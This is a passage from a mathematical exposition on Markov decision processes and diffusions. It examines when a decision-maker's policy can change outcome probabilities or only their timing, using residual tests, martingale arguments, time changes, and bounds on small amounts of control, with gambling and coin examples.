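Chen and Zhong show that a version of pure accumulation always gives the least spread. Always seeking the decisive evidence that could end the search soonest gives the greatest spread. In Zhong's example, this strategy is Poisson learning.

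### A finite test for the whole distribution

In a finite model, a similar one-step test can settle whether policies affect any part of the distribution of $T$. Let $u_n(s)$ be the probability that the process ends within $n$ steps from $s$ under a stationary reference policy $\pi$. To start with, $u_0$ is 1 at the absorbing states and 0 elsewhere. No policy changes the distribution of $T$ from any state if and only if

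$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u_n(s')=u_{n+1}(s)$$

for every transient state $s$, action $a$ and $n\ge0$.

If the equation fails for some action, taking that action once and then following $\pi$ gives a different probability of ending within $n+1$ steps. If it always holds, induction shows that all policies give the same probability of ending within any given number of steps. They agree for 0 steps. Suppose that they agree for $n$ steps. Whatever the first action is, the probability of ending within $n+1$ steps is then the expected value of $u_n$ at the next state, which equals $u_{n+1}(s)$ by the equation. The argument covers policies that use the history or randomise. It does not require $\pi$ to be proper, because it involves only a finite number of steps.

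With $m$ transient states, it is enough to check $n=0,1,\dots,m-1$. The probabilities of still running after $n$ steps form the column $Q^n\mathbf 1$, which has $m$ entries. Among any $m+1$ such columns, at least one is a linear combination of earlier ones. Let $Q^k\mathbf 1$ be the first, so $k\le m$. Multiplying by $Q$ repeatedly shows that all later columns are also combinations of the first $k$. For a given state and action, the equation to be checked is linear in this column:

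$$\sum_{s'\text{ transient}}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P_\pi(s,s')\big]\,(Q^n\mathbf 1)(s')=0.$$

If it holds for the first $k$ columns, it therefore holds for all of them.

In general the test cannot stop any earlier. Suppose a corridor has $m$ states and the process moves one state closer to the exit at each step, except that the decision-maker can choose to wait in the farthest state. From that state, the probability of ending within $m-1$ steps is zero whether or not the decision-maker waits once, so the wait first makes a difference at step $m$.

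For the model with twenty transient states and three actions in each, the test needs at most $20\times60=1{,}200$ sums, and often far fewer are enough to find a difference. In the (2, 1, 1) game, the test fails at $n=1$. The probability of finishing in one more round is $\tfrac12$ from (3, 1) and zero from (2, 2) or (2, 1, 1). Picking the two poorer players therefore gives an expected $u_1$ of 0, while picking the richest player and a poorer one gives $\tfrac14$. The mean check does not detect this difference because a timing residual adds up such differences over all $n$, and here they cancel.

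As with outcomes, a tiny difference per step can have a large effect if the process runs for a long time. If one action ends the process with probability 0.000001 per step and another with probability 0.000002, the test at $n=0$ finds a difference of only one in a million. But the process lasts a million steps on average if the policy always takes the first action, and half a million if it always takes the second.

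Computer scientists have studied a more general problem in which each state has a label and an observer sees only the sequence of labels. If the labels are "running" and "ended", the sequence reveals only $T$. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether every policy in an MDP gives label sequences the same probabilities as a given Markov chain does. The test answers this question for these two labels, with the reference policy's chain as the given chain. No algorithm can decide in general whether every policy in one MDP has a matching policy in a second MDP.

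In *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, Kiefer and Tang (2020) ask whether any stationary policy lets an observer distinguish two starting distributions. They use linear algebra to show that it is enough to check sequences shorter than the number of states.

### Delaying one outcome more than another

A decision-maker who cannot change the probability of any outcome may still be able to delay some outcomes more than others. The mean time among runs that end in outcome $j$ measures this "selective delay". To compute it for a proper stationary policy, note that $T$ counts the steps at which the process is still running. If the process is in transient state $v$ at one of these steps, it goes on to end in $j$ with probability $h_j(v)$. Adding up over all expected visits and dividing by the probability of $j$ gives

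$$E[T\mid J=j]=\frac{\sum_vN_{sv}\,h_j(v)}{h_j(s)}=\frac{(Nh_j)(s)}{h_j(s)},$$

where $h_j$ is restricted to the transient states.

Suppose the process moves from $s$ to $p$ or $q$ with probability 0.5 each. It ends in $A$ with probability 0.9 from $p$ and 0.1 from $q$, and otherwise in $B$. In both states, "fast" ends the process at once, while "slow" stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends it with the same split between $A$ and $B$. If the decision-maker is slow in $p$ and fast in $q$, the expected numbers of visits to $s$, $p$ and $q$ are 1, 5 and 0.5. The mean time among runs that end in $A$ is then

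$$\frac{1\times0.5+5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}{0.5}=10.1.$$

| In $p$ | In $q$ | Probability of $A$ | Mean time if $A$ | Mean time if $B$ | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.5 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.5 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Slow | Slow | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The decision-maker can delay $A$ selectively because $p$ makes $A$ more likely than $q$ does. If $h_j$ has the same value in every transient state that the process can reach, as in the two-speed example, then learning that the process is still running does not change the probability that it will end in $j$. If every outcome's $h_j$ is constant in this way, $J$ and $T$ are independent under every policy that is sure to end, and selective delay is impossible.

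A policy can change the mean duration for each outcome even if it cannot change the overall mean. In the (2, 1, 1) game, call the player with 2 units Ann and the others Bob and Cat. If Bob and Cat play first, the survivor then plays Ann with equal fortunes, and the mean duration is 5 rounds whoever wins. If Ann and Bob play until one of them is out and the survivor then plays Cat, the mean is 4 rounds when Ann wins, 5 when Bob wins and 7 when Cat wins. In both cases Ann wins half the time and the others a quarter each, so the overall mean for the second order is also $2+1.25+1.75=5$.

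A policy can change when each outcome tends to occur without changing the distribution of $T$. Suppose action $x$ ends the process in $A$ after one step or in $B$ after two, with equal probability, and action $y$ does the same with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. Both actions give each outcome probability 0.5, and under both the process is equally likely to take one step or two. The outcome test and the test for $T$ therefore show no difference between the actions, but the decision-maker can still choose which outcome comes early. Repeating the finite test for each outcome $j$, with the probability of ending in $j$ within $n$ steps in place of $u_n$, detects this control. If the outcome residuals are all zero, it is again enough to check $n$ from 0 to $m-1$.

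Finding the shortest or longest mean time for one outcome is usually harder than for $T$ as a whole. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, looks for policies that minimise the mean cost among successful runs of tasks that may fail. His formula divides by the probability of success, which depends on the policy, and his method has to include the cost so far in the state. Neither complication arises when every policy is proper and the outcome condition holds from every state. $E[T\mid J=j]$ is then a fraction whose denominator, $h_j(s)$, is the same for every policy, and whose numerator is the expected sum of $h_j(v)$ over all steps, where $v$ is the state in which each step is spent. An ordinary shortest-path calculation can therefore minimise or maximise it. In the example with $p$ and $q$, when $j$ is $A$, an extra step adds 0.9 to the sum in $p$ and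 0.1 in $q$, so slowness in $p$ delays $A$ nine times as much as slowness in $q$.

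## Finding out why the outcome probabilities stay fixed

Every outcome residual is zero both in the two-speed example and in red-and-black at fair odds, but the same change affects the two models differently. Suppose the favourable result becomes a little less likely under every action, so that "fast" and "slow" now send 45% of their exits to $A$ instead of 50%, and every bet wins with probability 0.45. In the two-speed example, $A$ then has probability 0.45 under every policy, so the decision-maker still controls only the timing. In red-and-black, the player can now change the chance of success by changing the stakes.

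The residual test shows that the outcome probabilities are fixed, but not why. There are four common reasons: only one outcome is reachable, actions change the waiting time but not where the process goes next, every action conserves some quantity on average, or actions lead to different states with the same absorption probabilities.

### Only one outcome is reachable

In a finite model, this reason depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Adding a transition into a second outcome can let the policy change the outcome probabilities. For example, if the driver with only one destination can break down on the way, the choice of road may affect whether they arrive. Adding an action that lets the process go on forever also lets the policy change these probabilities, if never ending counts as an outcome.

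With infinitely many states, the sizes of the probabilities matter too. The penny-matching gambler in Doyle and Snell's example, who can go into debt without limit, is certain to get one penny ahead eventually at fair odds. If he wins each game with probability $p<\tfrac12$, the same transitions are possible, but he is no longer certain to get ahead. His chance $x$ of ever doing so satisfies $x=p+(1-p)x^2$, because after a loss he has to gain two pennies, one after the other. The relevant solution is $x=p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.96 at $p=0.49$.

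### Different waiting times, same destinations

Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ moves the process out of state $s$ in one step. Suppose that when the process does move, it goes to $s'$ with a probability $K(s'|s)$ that does not depend on the action. The residual is then

$$\delta_j(s,a)=\lambda(s,a)\Big[\sum_{s'}K(s'|s)\,h_j(s')-h_j(s)\Big].$$

The bracket is the same for all actions. The action that the reference policy takes has a residual of zero and a positive $\lambda$, so the bracket is zero for that action and therefore for every action. This holds in the two-speed example, and also for von Neumann's coin if the bias is constant within each round and a whole round counts as one step.

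An analyst can check whether this is the reason by dividing each $P(s'|s,a)$ with $s'\ne s$ by $1-P(s|s,a)$ and comparing the results across actions, without computing any absorption probabilities. The property still holds after any change to $\lambda$ that keeps it positive, and after any change to $K$ that applies to all actions alike, as long as the process is still certain to end. It generally fails if the destinations change under only one action, as in the version of the two-speed example where only "slow" has 60/40 exits.

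### A quantity conserved on average

At fair odds, no stake changes the player's expected fortune. More generally, suppose that a bounded function $f$ of the state satisfies $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)f(s')=f(s)$ for every transient state and action, and that the process is certain to end in $A$ or $B$. The expected final value of $f$ must equal its starting value, so if $f(A)\neq f(B)$,

$$\Pr(J=A)=\frac{f(s)-f(B)}{f(A)-f(B)}.$$

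The absorption probabilities $h_j$ are such functions in every model that satisfies the outcome condition. Finding one explains little if the analyst had to solve the whole model to get it. The player's fortune is more informative because anyone can check it one bet at a time, without knowing the rest of the game. The casino could therefore add new fair bets at any fortune, such as staking 1 unit to win 3 with probability $\tfrac14$, without changing the chance of success, provided no bet can take the player past the target.

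The formula needs $f$ to take only one value at each outcome. Suppose a player with 4 units and a target of 8 can stake all 4 to win 12 with probability $\tfrac14$. The bet is fair, but it leaves the player with 16 units or nothing, so the chance of reaching at least 8 is 25% instead of 50%. The formula does not apply here because "success" could mean finishing with 8 units or with 16.

A third outcome can cause the same problem. If the player may also cash out with 4 units, cashing out and betting have the same expected result but lead to different outcomes. One conserved quantity gives one equation. Together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, this is enough to determine two probabilities but not three. In Grigorescu and Yao's game with several players, each player's fortune is conserved separately, which gives enough equations to determine every player's chance of winning.

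Any change that gives some bet a nonzero average gain or loss, such as the house edge in the earlier example, removes the guarantee.

### Different routes with equal absorption probabilities

Suppose "left" leads from $s$ to $p$ and "right" leads to $q$. From $p$, the process ends at once in $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.5 each. From $q$, it waits ten steps and then ends in $A$ or $B$ with the same probabilities, so the decision-maker in $s$ has delay-only control. If the probabilities from $p$ change to 0.6 for $A$ and 0.4 for $B$, the decision-maker can choose between a 0.6 and a 0.5 probability of $A$, even though "left" and "right" still lead to the same states.

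The equality can also be between averages. In the earlier model with states $u$ and $v$, action 1 in $u$ eventually leads to $A$ with probability $0.4h_A(v)+0.2$, and action 2 does so with probability $\tfrac23h_A(v)$. These are equal only if $h_A(v)=0.75$. If action 1 in $v$ instead led to $A$ with probability 0.7, and the decision-maker always took it, the two actions in $u$ would give $A$ probabilities of 0.48 and about 0.467.

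This is usually the most fragile reason, though less so in some cases. If $q$ only delays the process and always leads to $p$, a change to the exits from $p$ affects both routes equally. If the two routes are symmetric, the equality survives any change that preserves the symmetry. If the routes neither rejoin nor are symmetric, the equality may be a numerical coincidence, and an analyst who has only estimated the numbers should not rely on it.

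Outcome probabilities can stay fixed for several reasons in the same model. For example, a casino might offer a fast table and a slow table, both at fair odds. The choice of table doesn't affect the probability of success because it changes only the waiting time, and the choice of stake doesn't affect it because fair bets leave the expected fortune unchanged. If both tables had the same house edge, the choice of stake would affect the probability of success, but the choice of table still would not.

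### Changing the clock in continuous time

A continuous-time Markov chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ at a rate $q(s,s')$, which means that in a very short time $dt$ it makes this move with probability $q(s,s')\,dt$. Let $q(s)$ be the sum of the rates out of $s$. The chain stays in $s$ for a random time with mean $1/q(s)$ and then goes to $s'$ with probability $q(s,s')/q(s)$. If we multiply every rate out of $s$ by the same positive factor $c(s)$, the factor cancels in this fraction, so the sequence of states visited keeps the same probabilities. Only the time spent in $s$ changes, and its mean becomes $1/(c(s)q(s))$.

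The man walking between his home and a bar starts at corner 2 and visits it twice on average, counting the start. If he leaves each corner at a total rate of one per minute, his walk lasts 4 minutes on average. Halving both rates at corner 2 raises that mean to 6 minutes, but his chance of getting home stays at $\tfrac12$. Doubling only the rate towards home at corner 2 raises that chance to $\tfrac23$.

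Chemists rely on the same cancellation. *Prediction of Kinetic Product Ratios* quotes the standard definition of "kinetic control", under which competing reactions yield products in proportion to their relative rates. Speeding up all the reactions by the same factor therefore gives the same mixture sooner. Under thermodynamic control, the products can turn into one another, so they are not absorbing states and this argument does not apply.

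The decision-maker may vary the factor over time and base it on everything that has happened so far. The factor cancels in the probabilities of the possible destinations, whatever its value at the moment of a jump. But the process must still be certain to end. Suppose its only state leads to an outcome at rate 1, and the decision-maker multiplies this rate by $e^{-t}$ at time $t$. The total rate over all future time is then $\int_0^\infty e^{-t}dt=1$, so the process has probability $e^{-1}$, about 37%, of never ending.

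Walsh (1984), in *On the Chacon-Jamison Theorem*, compares a change of clock to a film shown on a projector that runs at an erratic speed. The audience sees the same events in the same order, and under certain conditions they can work out the projector's speed from a single showing. If the film shows Brownian motion (continuous random movement with no drift), they can add up the squares of many tiny movements, because this sum measures the time that passed during filming. They can't do this if the process stops for random, exponentially distributed times, as a continuous-time Markov chain does, because a long pause might mean either that the projector was slow or that the process happened to stay put.

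### Scale and speed

For a process that moves continuously along a line, one can separate what determines the outcome from what determines the time. A diffusion at position $x$ moves by $\mu(x)\,dt$ on average in a short time $dt$, with variance $\sigma^2(x)\,dt$. The function $\mu$ is called the drift. Let the process stop at 0 or 1, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that it stops at 1. As in a chain, $h$ must equal its own expected value a moment later. Expanding $h$ to second order gives an expected change of

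$$\big(\mu h'+\tfrac12\sigma^2h''\big)dt=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{h''}{h'}=-\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Integrating twice, with $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$, gives

$$s(x)=\int_0^x\exp\Big(-\int_0^y\frac{2\mu(z)}{\sigma^2(z)}\,dz\Big)dy,\qquad h(x)=\frac{s(x)}{s(1)}.$$

The function $s$, called the scale function, depends on drift and variance only through their ratio, so doubling both at any position does not change the outcome probabilities.

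The mean time $t(x)$ until the process stops must fall by $dt$ on average during each short time $dt$. Dividing the resulting equation by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\tfrac12t''+\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}t'=-\frac1{\sigma^2}.$$

The variance now also appears on its own, on the right-hand side. With no drift and a constant variance, $t''=-2/\sigma^2$, and since $t$ is zero at both ends,

$$t(x)=\frac{x(1-x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

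This is the continuous version of the formula for timid play at fair odds. Measured as a fraction of the target $a$, a player's fortune moves by $1/a$ in each game, so its variance is $1/a^2$ per game. For a player who starts at the fraction $x/a$, the formula gives $x(a-x)$ games.

With a constant drift $\mu\ne0$, the mean final position equals both $h(x)$ and $x+\mu\,t(x)$, so $t(x)=(h(x)-x)/\mu$. The table compares five diffusions that start at $\tfrac12$.

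| Drift $\mu$ | Variance $\sigma^2$ | Ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ | Probability of stopping at 1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.245 |
| −2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.061 |
| −0.5 | 4 | −0.125 | 0.469 | 0.062 |

A decision-maker who can switch between the two driftless diffusions has delay-only control. Adding a drift of −0.5 to both creates outcome control, because the ratios then differ, as the third and fifth rows show. Delay-only control is preserved only if the added drift is proportional to the variance, as in the third and fourth rows.

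When the variance depends on position, the speed measure describes how long the process spends in each region. For a driftless diffusion, it gives a small interval $dy$ the weight $dy/\sigma^2(y)$, and the mean time to stop is

$$t(x)=2\int_0^1\min(x,y)\,\big[1-\max(x,y)\big]\,\frac{dy}{\sigma^2(y)}.$$

If the variance is 1 below $\tfrac12$ and 4 above it, a process that starts at $\tfrac12$ takes 0.156 units of time on average to stop and is still equally likely to stop at either end. The name "speed measure" is misleading because the process moves slowly where the measure is large, as Li (2022) notes in *On diffusions with discontinuous scales*. Replacing $x$ with the scale function $s(x)$ as the coordinate removes any drift, so the same method works for diffusions with drift. Li also recalls that the scale function and the speed measure together determine the whole process if it can reach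 any interior point from any other and cannot stop in the interior.

*Continuous-Time Red and Black* considers a player who chooses the drift and variance at every instant from a set that depends on the current position. To maximise the probability of reaching 1, the player should choose the largest available ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$. This explains why bold play is best at unfair odds. The drift of a bet is proportional to the stake and its variance to the square of the stake, so the ratio is proportional to one over the stake, and a larger stake brings a negative ratio closer to zero. At fair odds the ratio is always zero, and no choice of stakes is better than another. (This holds only without a time limit: according to *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time*, a player with a deadline should maximise both $\sigma$ and the ratio if possible.)

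### When two processes differ only in their clocks

A change of clock preserves more than the final outcome. For any set of states, it also preserves the probability that the process ever enters the set and the probabilities of where it first does so, as long as the clock does not stop early. Together, these probabilities are called the hitting distribution of the set. Blumenthal, Getoor and McKean (1962), in *Markov processes with identical hitting distributions*, announced a converse. Take two Markov processes on the same space whose laws do not change over time and which satisfy some standard regularity conditions. Suppose that:

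- from every starting point, both processes have the same hitting distribution for every compact set (on a line, every closed and bounded set);
- the space is the union of a growing sequence of compact sets, and one of the processes is certain to leave each of them.

Then a continuous, possibly random change of clock gives that process the same transition probabilities as the other. Blumenthal and colleagues add that the second condition is usually unnecessary and that the result also covers processes that end after a finite time.

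For a finite continuous-time chain, the proof is short. If the process starts in $s$ and the set contains all the other states, the first state it enters in the set is the next state it visits, so equal hitting distributions mean equal probabilities for the next state. Applying this to every transient state shows that the rates out of each state in one chain are proportional to those in the other. The clock must then run faster or slower in each state by the ratio of the total rates. Walsh makes the same adjustment for states where a more general process pauses. He also notes that his proof uses only the sets that the process enters when it first moves a small distance from its current position.

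Csink and Øksendal (1983), in *Stochastic harmonic morphisms*, show that two diffusions have the same hitting distributions if and only if one is a time change of the other. An equivalent condition is that every smooth function that is harmonic for one diffusion on any open region is also harmonic for the other there. McKean and Tanaka (1961), in *Additive functionals of the Brownian path*, had already shown that any diffusion with the hitting probabilities of Brownian motion is Brownian motion run on a different clock, which is determined by a speed measure.

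Equal outcome probabilities don't show that two policies differ only in timing, because they give the hitting distribution of only one set, the absorbing states. At fair odds, a player who starts with 4 units and wants 8 succeeds with probability $\tfrac12$ under both timid and bold play. But the timid player has exactly 5 units at some point with probability $\tfrac45$, while the bold player goes straight to 0 or 8. A continuous change of clock can make timid play faster or slower, but cannot make it skip the fortunes in between. The theorem therefore separates models in which actions affect only the waiting time from those in which they affect the route.

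*Markov processes with identical hitting probabilities* (Glover, 1983) weakens the first condition for processes that eventually leave every bounded region, under an additional continuity assumption. The two processes then need only have the same probability of ever entering each compact set, and may differ in where they enter it. The probabilities must still agree for every compact set, not only for the final outcomes.

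One-dimensional diffusions are an exception. If two of them on $[0,1]$ have the same probability of stopping at 1 from every starting point, they have the same scale function, apart from a constant factor. The scale function also gives the exit probabilities for every smaller interval, so the two processes differ only in timing. This holds because a continuous path on a line must pass through every point between its start and its end.

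### Fixed in every run or only in probability

Jacka, Warren and Windridge (2011), in *Minimizing the time to a decision*, consider three independent copies of a diffusion on $[0,1]$, each of which eventually stops at 0 or 1. The end where at least two of them stop is the majority decision. An observer runs the diffusions one at a time, switching between them freely, until two have stopped at the same end. The order cannot alter the decision, because each diffusion follows the same path whenever the observer chooses to run it. The observer controls only how long it takes to find out the answer. (They may never find out if they run only one diffusion.)

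The fastest strategy is to always run the diffusion whose current value lies between the other two. Jacka and colleagues prove that, at every time $t$, this strategy has the smallest probability of still being undecided. If the diffusions are Brownian motions that start at $\tfrac12$, running all three to the end takes 0.75 units of time on average. Running two, and the third only if they disagree, takes 0.625. Solving the paper's equations for the mean time of the fastest strategy gives $3\ln2-\tfrac32$, or about 0.579.

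Fair betting fixes the probability of success, but the policy can still change which runs succeed. Suppose two players start with 4 units, aim for 8 and bet on the same sequence of results: a win, followed by five losses. The bold player stakes all 4 units on the first bet and reaches 8. The timid player stakes 1 unit at a time, rises to 5 and then loses everything. Both policies succeed with probability $\tfrac12$, but the players end differently in $\tfrac38$ of all runs, because the timid player still has a $\tfrac38$ chance of ruin after an initial win and a $\tfrac38$ chance of success after an initial loss.

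A player who knew the results in advance could exploit this. If they could choose only between bold and timid play, they would succeed whenever either policy would, which has probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{11}{16}$. Seeing just the next result before each stake is more useful still if the player can then stake any permitted amount. They should stake as much as allowed before a win and only 1 unit before a loss. The probability $g(x)$ of success from $x$ units then satisfies

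$$g(x)=\tfrac12\,g(\min(2x,8))+\tfrac12\,g(x-1),$$

with $g(0)=0$ and $g(8)=1$. Solving this gives $g(4)=\tfrac{33}{37}$, or about 0.89. A player trying to lose could lower the probability to $\tfrac4{37}$, or about 0.11.

The martingale proof doesn't cover these players because it lets the stake depend on past results but not on the next one. A correct model of their game would include the next result in the state, and some residuals would then be nonzero. In the majority problem, an observer who knew all three paths could save time by running only two diffusions that would agree, but the decision would be the same.

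Transition probabilities alone do not show which kind of case a model describes, because they do not specify what would have happened in the same run under a different action. In the two-speed example, the outcome might be fixed from the start, with the speed affecting only when it is revealed. Knowing the outcome in advance would then not help anyone change it. Alternatively, the process might draw a new result at every step, independently for each action. A decision-maker who could see the next result of "fast" could then choose it whenever it led to $A$ and choose "slow" otherwise. The probability $x$ of ending in $A$ would satisfy $x=0.5+0.5(0.05+0.9x)$, which gives about 0.95 instead of 0.5. Both versions have the same transition probabilities and pass the same residual test.

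## Measuring small amounts of outcome control

Residuals computed from estimated transition probabilities will almost never be exactly zero, because sampling error alone makes them nonzero. A real process may also come close to delay-only control without having it. In both cases, the analyst needs to know how far a policy can move the outcome probabilities, which depends on the size of the residuals and how long the process runs.

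### Adding up the residuals

As before, take $h_j$ from a proper stationary reference policy $\pi$. Let some other policy take action $a_n$ in state $X_n$ at step $n$. By the definition of the residual, the expected change in $h_j$ during that step, given the history and the action, is $\delta_j(X_n,a_n)$. Adding up the changes over the first $m$ steps gives

$$E[h_j(X_m)]=h_j(s)+E\Big[\sum_{n<\min(T,m)}\delta_j(X_n,a_n)\Big].$$

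If the other policy is proper, $h_j(X_m)$ settles at 1 in runs that end in $j$ and at 0 in all others, so the left-hand side tends to $\Pr(J=j)$. No residual is larger than 1 in size, so the sum is never larger than $T$. If the mean of $T$ is finite, the right-hand side therefore converges as well, and

$$\Pr(J=j)=h_j(s)+E\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\delta_j(X_n,a_n)\Big].$$

A policy changes the probability of an outcome by exactly the expected sum of the residuals it collects along the way. If no residual is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, then

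$$\big|\Pr(J=j)-h_j(s)\big|\le\varepsilon\,E[T],$$

where $E[T]$ is the mean time under the other policy, not under $\pi$. The bound also gives a minimum price for outcome control. If the residuals are at most 0.0001, a policy that shifts an outcome by one percentage point must take at least 100 steps on average.

The true shift can be much smaller than the bound, because residuals of opposite sign cancel and many steps have a residual of zero. In the earlier model with states $u$, $v$ and $w$, the largest residual for $A$ is 0.25. A decision-maker who takes action 2 in $w$ and then action 1 in $v$ needs two steps, so the bound is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. But only the first step has a nonzero residual, so the true shift is 0.25.

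### A small bias and a long delay

Suppose "fast" leads to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.5 each. "Slow" leads to $A$ with probability 0.0011 and to $B$ with probability 0.0009, and otherwise stays. With "always fast" as the reference policy, the residual of "slow" for $A$ is

$$0.0011+0.998\times0.5-0.5=0.0001.$$

One slow step thus raises the probability of $A$ by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But a policy that always chooses "slow" takes $1/0.002=500$ steps on average, so it raises the probability by $500\times0.0001=0.05$, from 0.5 to 0.55. Dividing the probability of exiting to $A$ on a slow step by the total exit probability confirms this: $0.0011/0.002=0.55$.

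| Policy | Mean number of slow steps | Mean time | Probability of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slow once, then fast | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5001 |
| Slow up to 100 times, then fast | 90.7 | 91.5 | 0.509 |
| Slow up to 500 times, then fast | 316.2 | 316.6 | 0.532 |
| Always slow | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |

No threshold for the residual is safe on its own. If "slow" leaves with probability $q$ per step and 55% of its exits go to $A$, its residual is $0.05q$ and its mean time is $1/q$. At $q=10^{-9}$ the residual is $5\times10^{-11}$, which an analyst could mistake for a rounding error, but a policy that always chooses "slow" still ends in $A$ with probability 0.55.

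The size of the residuals also depends on the reference policy. If the reference is "always slow", then $h_A=0.55$ and the residual of "fast" is $-0.05$, 500 times the size of the residual of "slow" in the first calculation. The two policies still differ by 0.05, but the difference now comes from a single step. The largest residual alone is therefore hard to interpret.

### Errors in the model

The derivation used only that $h_j$ is bounded and equals 1 at $j$ and 0 at the other outcomes. Any other function $f$ with these properties can replace $h_j$ if the expected one-step changes in $f$ replace the residuals. In red-and-black, $f(x)=x/a$ changes by $-(1-2p)y/a$ on average when the player stakes $y$, and adding up these changes over all bets gives the total-stake formula from the earlier section.

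That formula shows how much a tiny house edge can matter. Suppose the edge $1-2p$ is one in a million and a player has 500,000 units and a target of 1,000,000. Bold play succeeds with probability 0.4999995. Timid play succeeds with probability only 0.269, because each game lowers the expected value of $x/a$ by one trillionth and play lasts about 231 billion games on average.

The same substitution shows how errors in the transition probabilities affect the outcomes. Suppose a model satisfies the outcome condition exactly and, for each state and action, the true probability of moving into any given set of states is within $\eta$ of the model's. Let $f$ be the model's $h_j$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, its expected change per step in the true process is at most $\eta$ in absolute value. Under every policy, the true probability of outcome $j$ is therefore within $\eta\,E[T]$ of the model's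 value.

The 60/40 version of the first two-speed example reaches this limit, since $\eta=0.01$ and a mean time of 10 steps give a shift of 0.1. Because the limit grows with the mean time, an error that is harmless over ten steps may be serious over a thousand.

### Agreement within a tolerance

The bound may be too loose to show whether a process meets a given tolerance, but computing the minimum and maximum probabilities does show this. Gerlach and colleagues test approximate scheduler independence this way, because all policies agree to within $\varepsilon$ exactly when the maximum minus the minimum is at most $\varepsilon$.

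A solver usually gives only lower and upper bounds on the maximum and the minimum. The property holds if the upper bound on the maximum exceeds the lower bound on the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$, and fails if the lower bound on the maximum exceeds the upper bound on the minimum by more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "inconclusive". With $\varepsilon=0$, the bounds can disprove the property but can confirm it only if the upper bound on the maximum equals the lower bound on the minimum. Testing for exact equality therefore requires the residual test in exact arithmetic.

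The calculation takes polynomial time because the two policies can be optimised separately. Gerlach and colleagues prove that comparisons of weighted sums of probabilities also take polynomial time if all the target states are absorbing, or if the number of target sets is at most a fixed constant. Otherwise their algorithm has to record which target sets a run has visited, and with $m$ target sets this can multiply the size of the model by $2^m$. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely.

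It is hard to decide whether some deterministic stationary policy makes two probabilities exactly equal, and Gerlach and colleagues show that it remains hard when a tolerance is allowed. Their proof encodes a route-finding puzzle in which a traveller moves between towns, each move fails with probability ½, and the traveller may stop safely in any town. A deterministic stationary policy that returned to a town would repeat the same loop and never stop safely, so a successful route visits each town at most once. Its probability of success matches a preset value only if it visits every town, and no fast general method is known for finding such routes. The problem is no longer hard if policies may randomise and use memory, because mixing the best and worst policies gives every probability in between.

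In the experiments, running time depended as much on the model's structure as on its size. On a laptop, the tool took 48 seconds to check the robot and janitor on a grid with sides of 200 cells, a model with about 8 million states. It took 6 seconds on a grid half as wide, where HyperPAYNT, an older tool that searches through deterministic stationary policies, did not finish within an hour. But the new tool took about 23 minutes to check a version of von Neumann's coin with only 250,000 states. Gerlach and colleagues attribute the slow convergence in such models to their many cycles. Processes that allow long delays often have many cycles too, so they may be slow to check by this method.

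### Three or more outcomes

Small differences in the probabilities of individual outcomes can add up. If two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each of $k$ outcomes, they can differ by up to $k\varepsilon/2$ in the probability of a group of outcomes. For six outcomes and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the group's probability can differ by up to 0.03.

The outcome condition concerns all policies, so an analyst can check it one outcome at a time. The later paper by Gerlach and colleagues treats a different problem, whether a single policy can achieve several things at once. Their example is a six-sided die simulated by coin flips, where the policy picks a bias between 0.59 and 0.61 for each flip and the goal is to make the six results equally likely. With a method called the fast dice roller, one policy can keep the two probabilities in every compared pair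 within 0.13 of each other. With the Knuth–Yao method, the smallest tolerance that any policy can achieve is 0.15.

A decision-maker can also have partial control, in which some combinations of the outcome probabilities are fixed and others are not. As explained earlier, a function $f$ that is harmonic under every action keeps its expected value to the end under every proper policy:

$$\sum_j f(j)\,\Pr(J=j)=f(s).$$

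This equation fixes one linear combination of the outcome probabilities. The constant function $f=1$ is always harmonic, and its equation is just the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Each independent harmonic function removes one degree of freedom, so with $k$ outcomes and $d$ such functions, including the constant one, a policy can vary the probabilities in at most $k-d$ independent directions.

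The residuals for all $k$ outcomes form a table with one row for each action in each reachable state. A combination of the outcome probabilities with coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_k$ is the same under every proper policy if and only if $\sum_j c_j\delta_j(s,a)=0$ for every row, because $\sum_j c_jh_j$ is then harmonic under every action. The number of independent directions is therefore exactly the rank of the table (the number of linearly independent rows). The outcome condition holds when the rank is zero.

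An example is the earlier player at fair odds with 4 units and a target of 8, who may cash out when holding exactly 4. If the reference policy never cashes out, every bet has residuals of zero. Cashing out changes the probability of ruin by $-\tfrac12$, of cashing out by $+1$ and of success by $-\tfrac12$. The table has rank one, so the player controls one number, the probability of cashing out.

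The player's fortune supplies the second equation. Its expected final value must be 4, so

$$4\Pr(\text{cash out})+8\Pr(\text{success})=4.$$

Since the three probabilities sum to 1, ruin and success must be equally likely, whatever the player does. The ranges of the separate probabilities (0 to 1 for cashing out, 0 to 0.5 for each of the others) do not show this. For example, no policy gives a 40% chance of success and a 10% chance of ruin, although both values are within those ranges. Merging labels would not reveal the constraint either, because the player can change the probability of every group of one or two outcomes.

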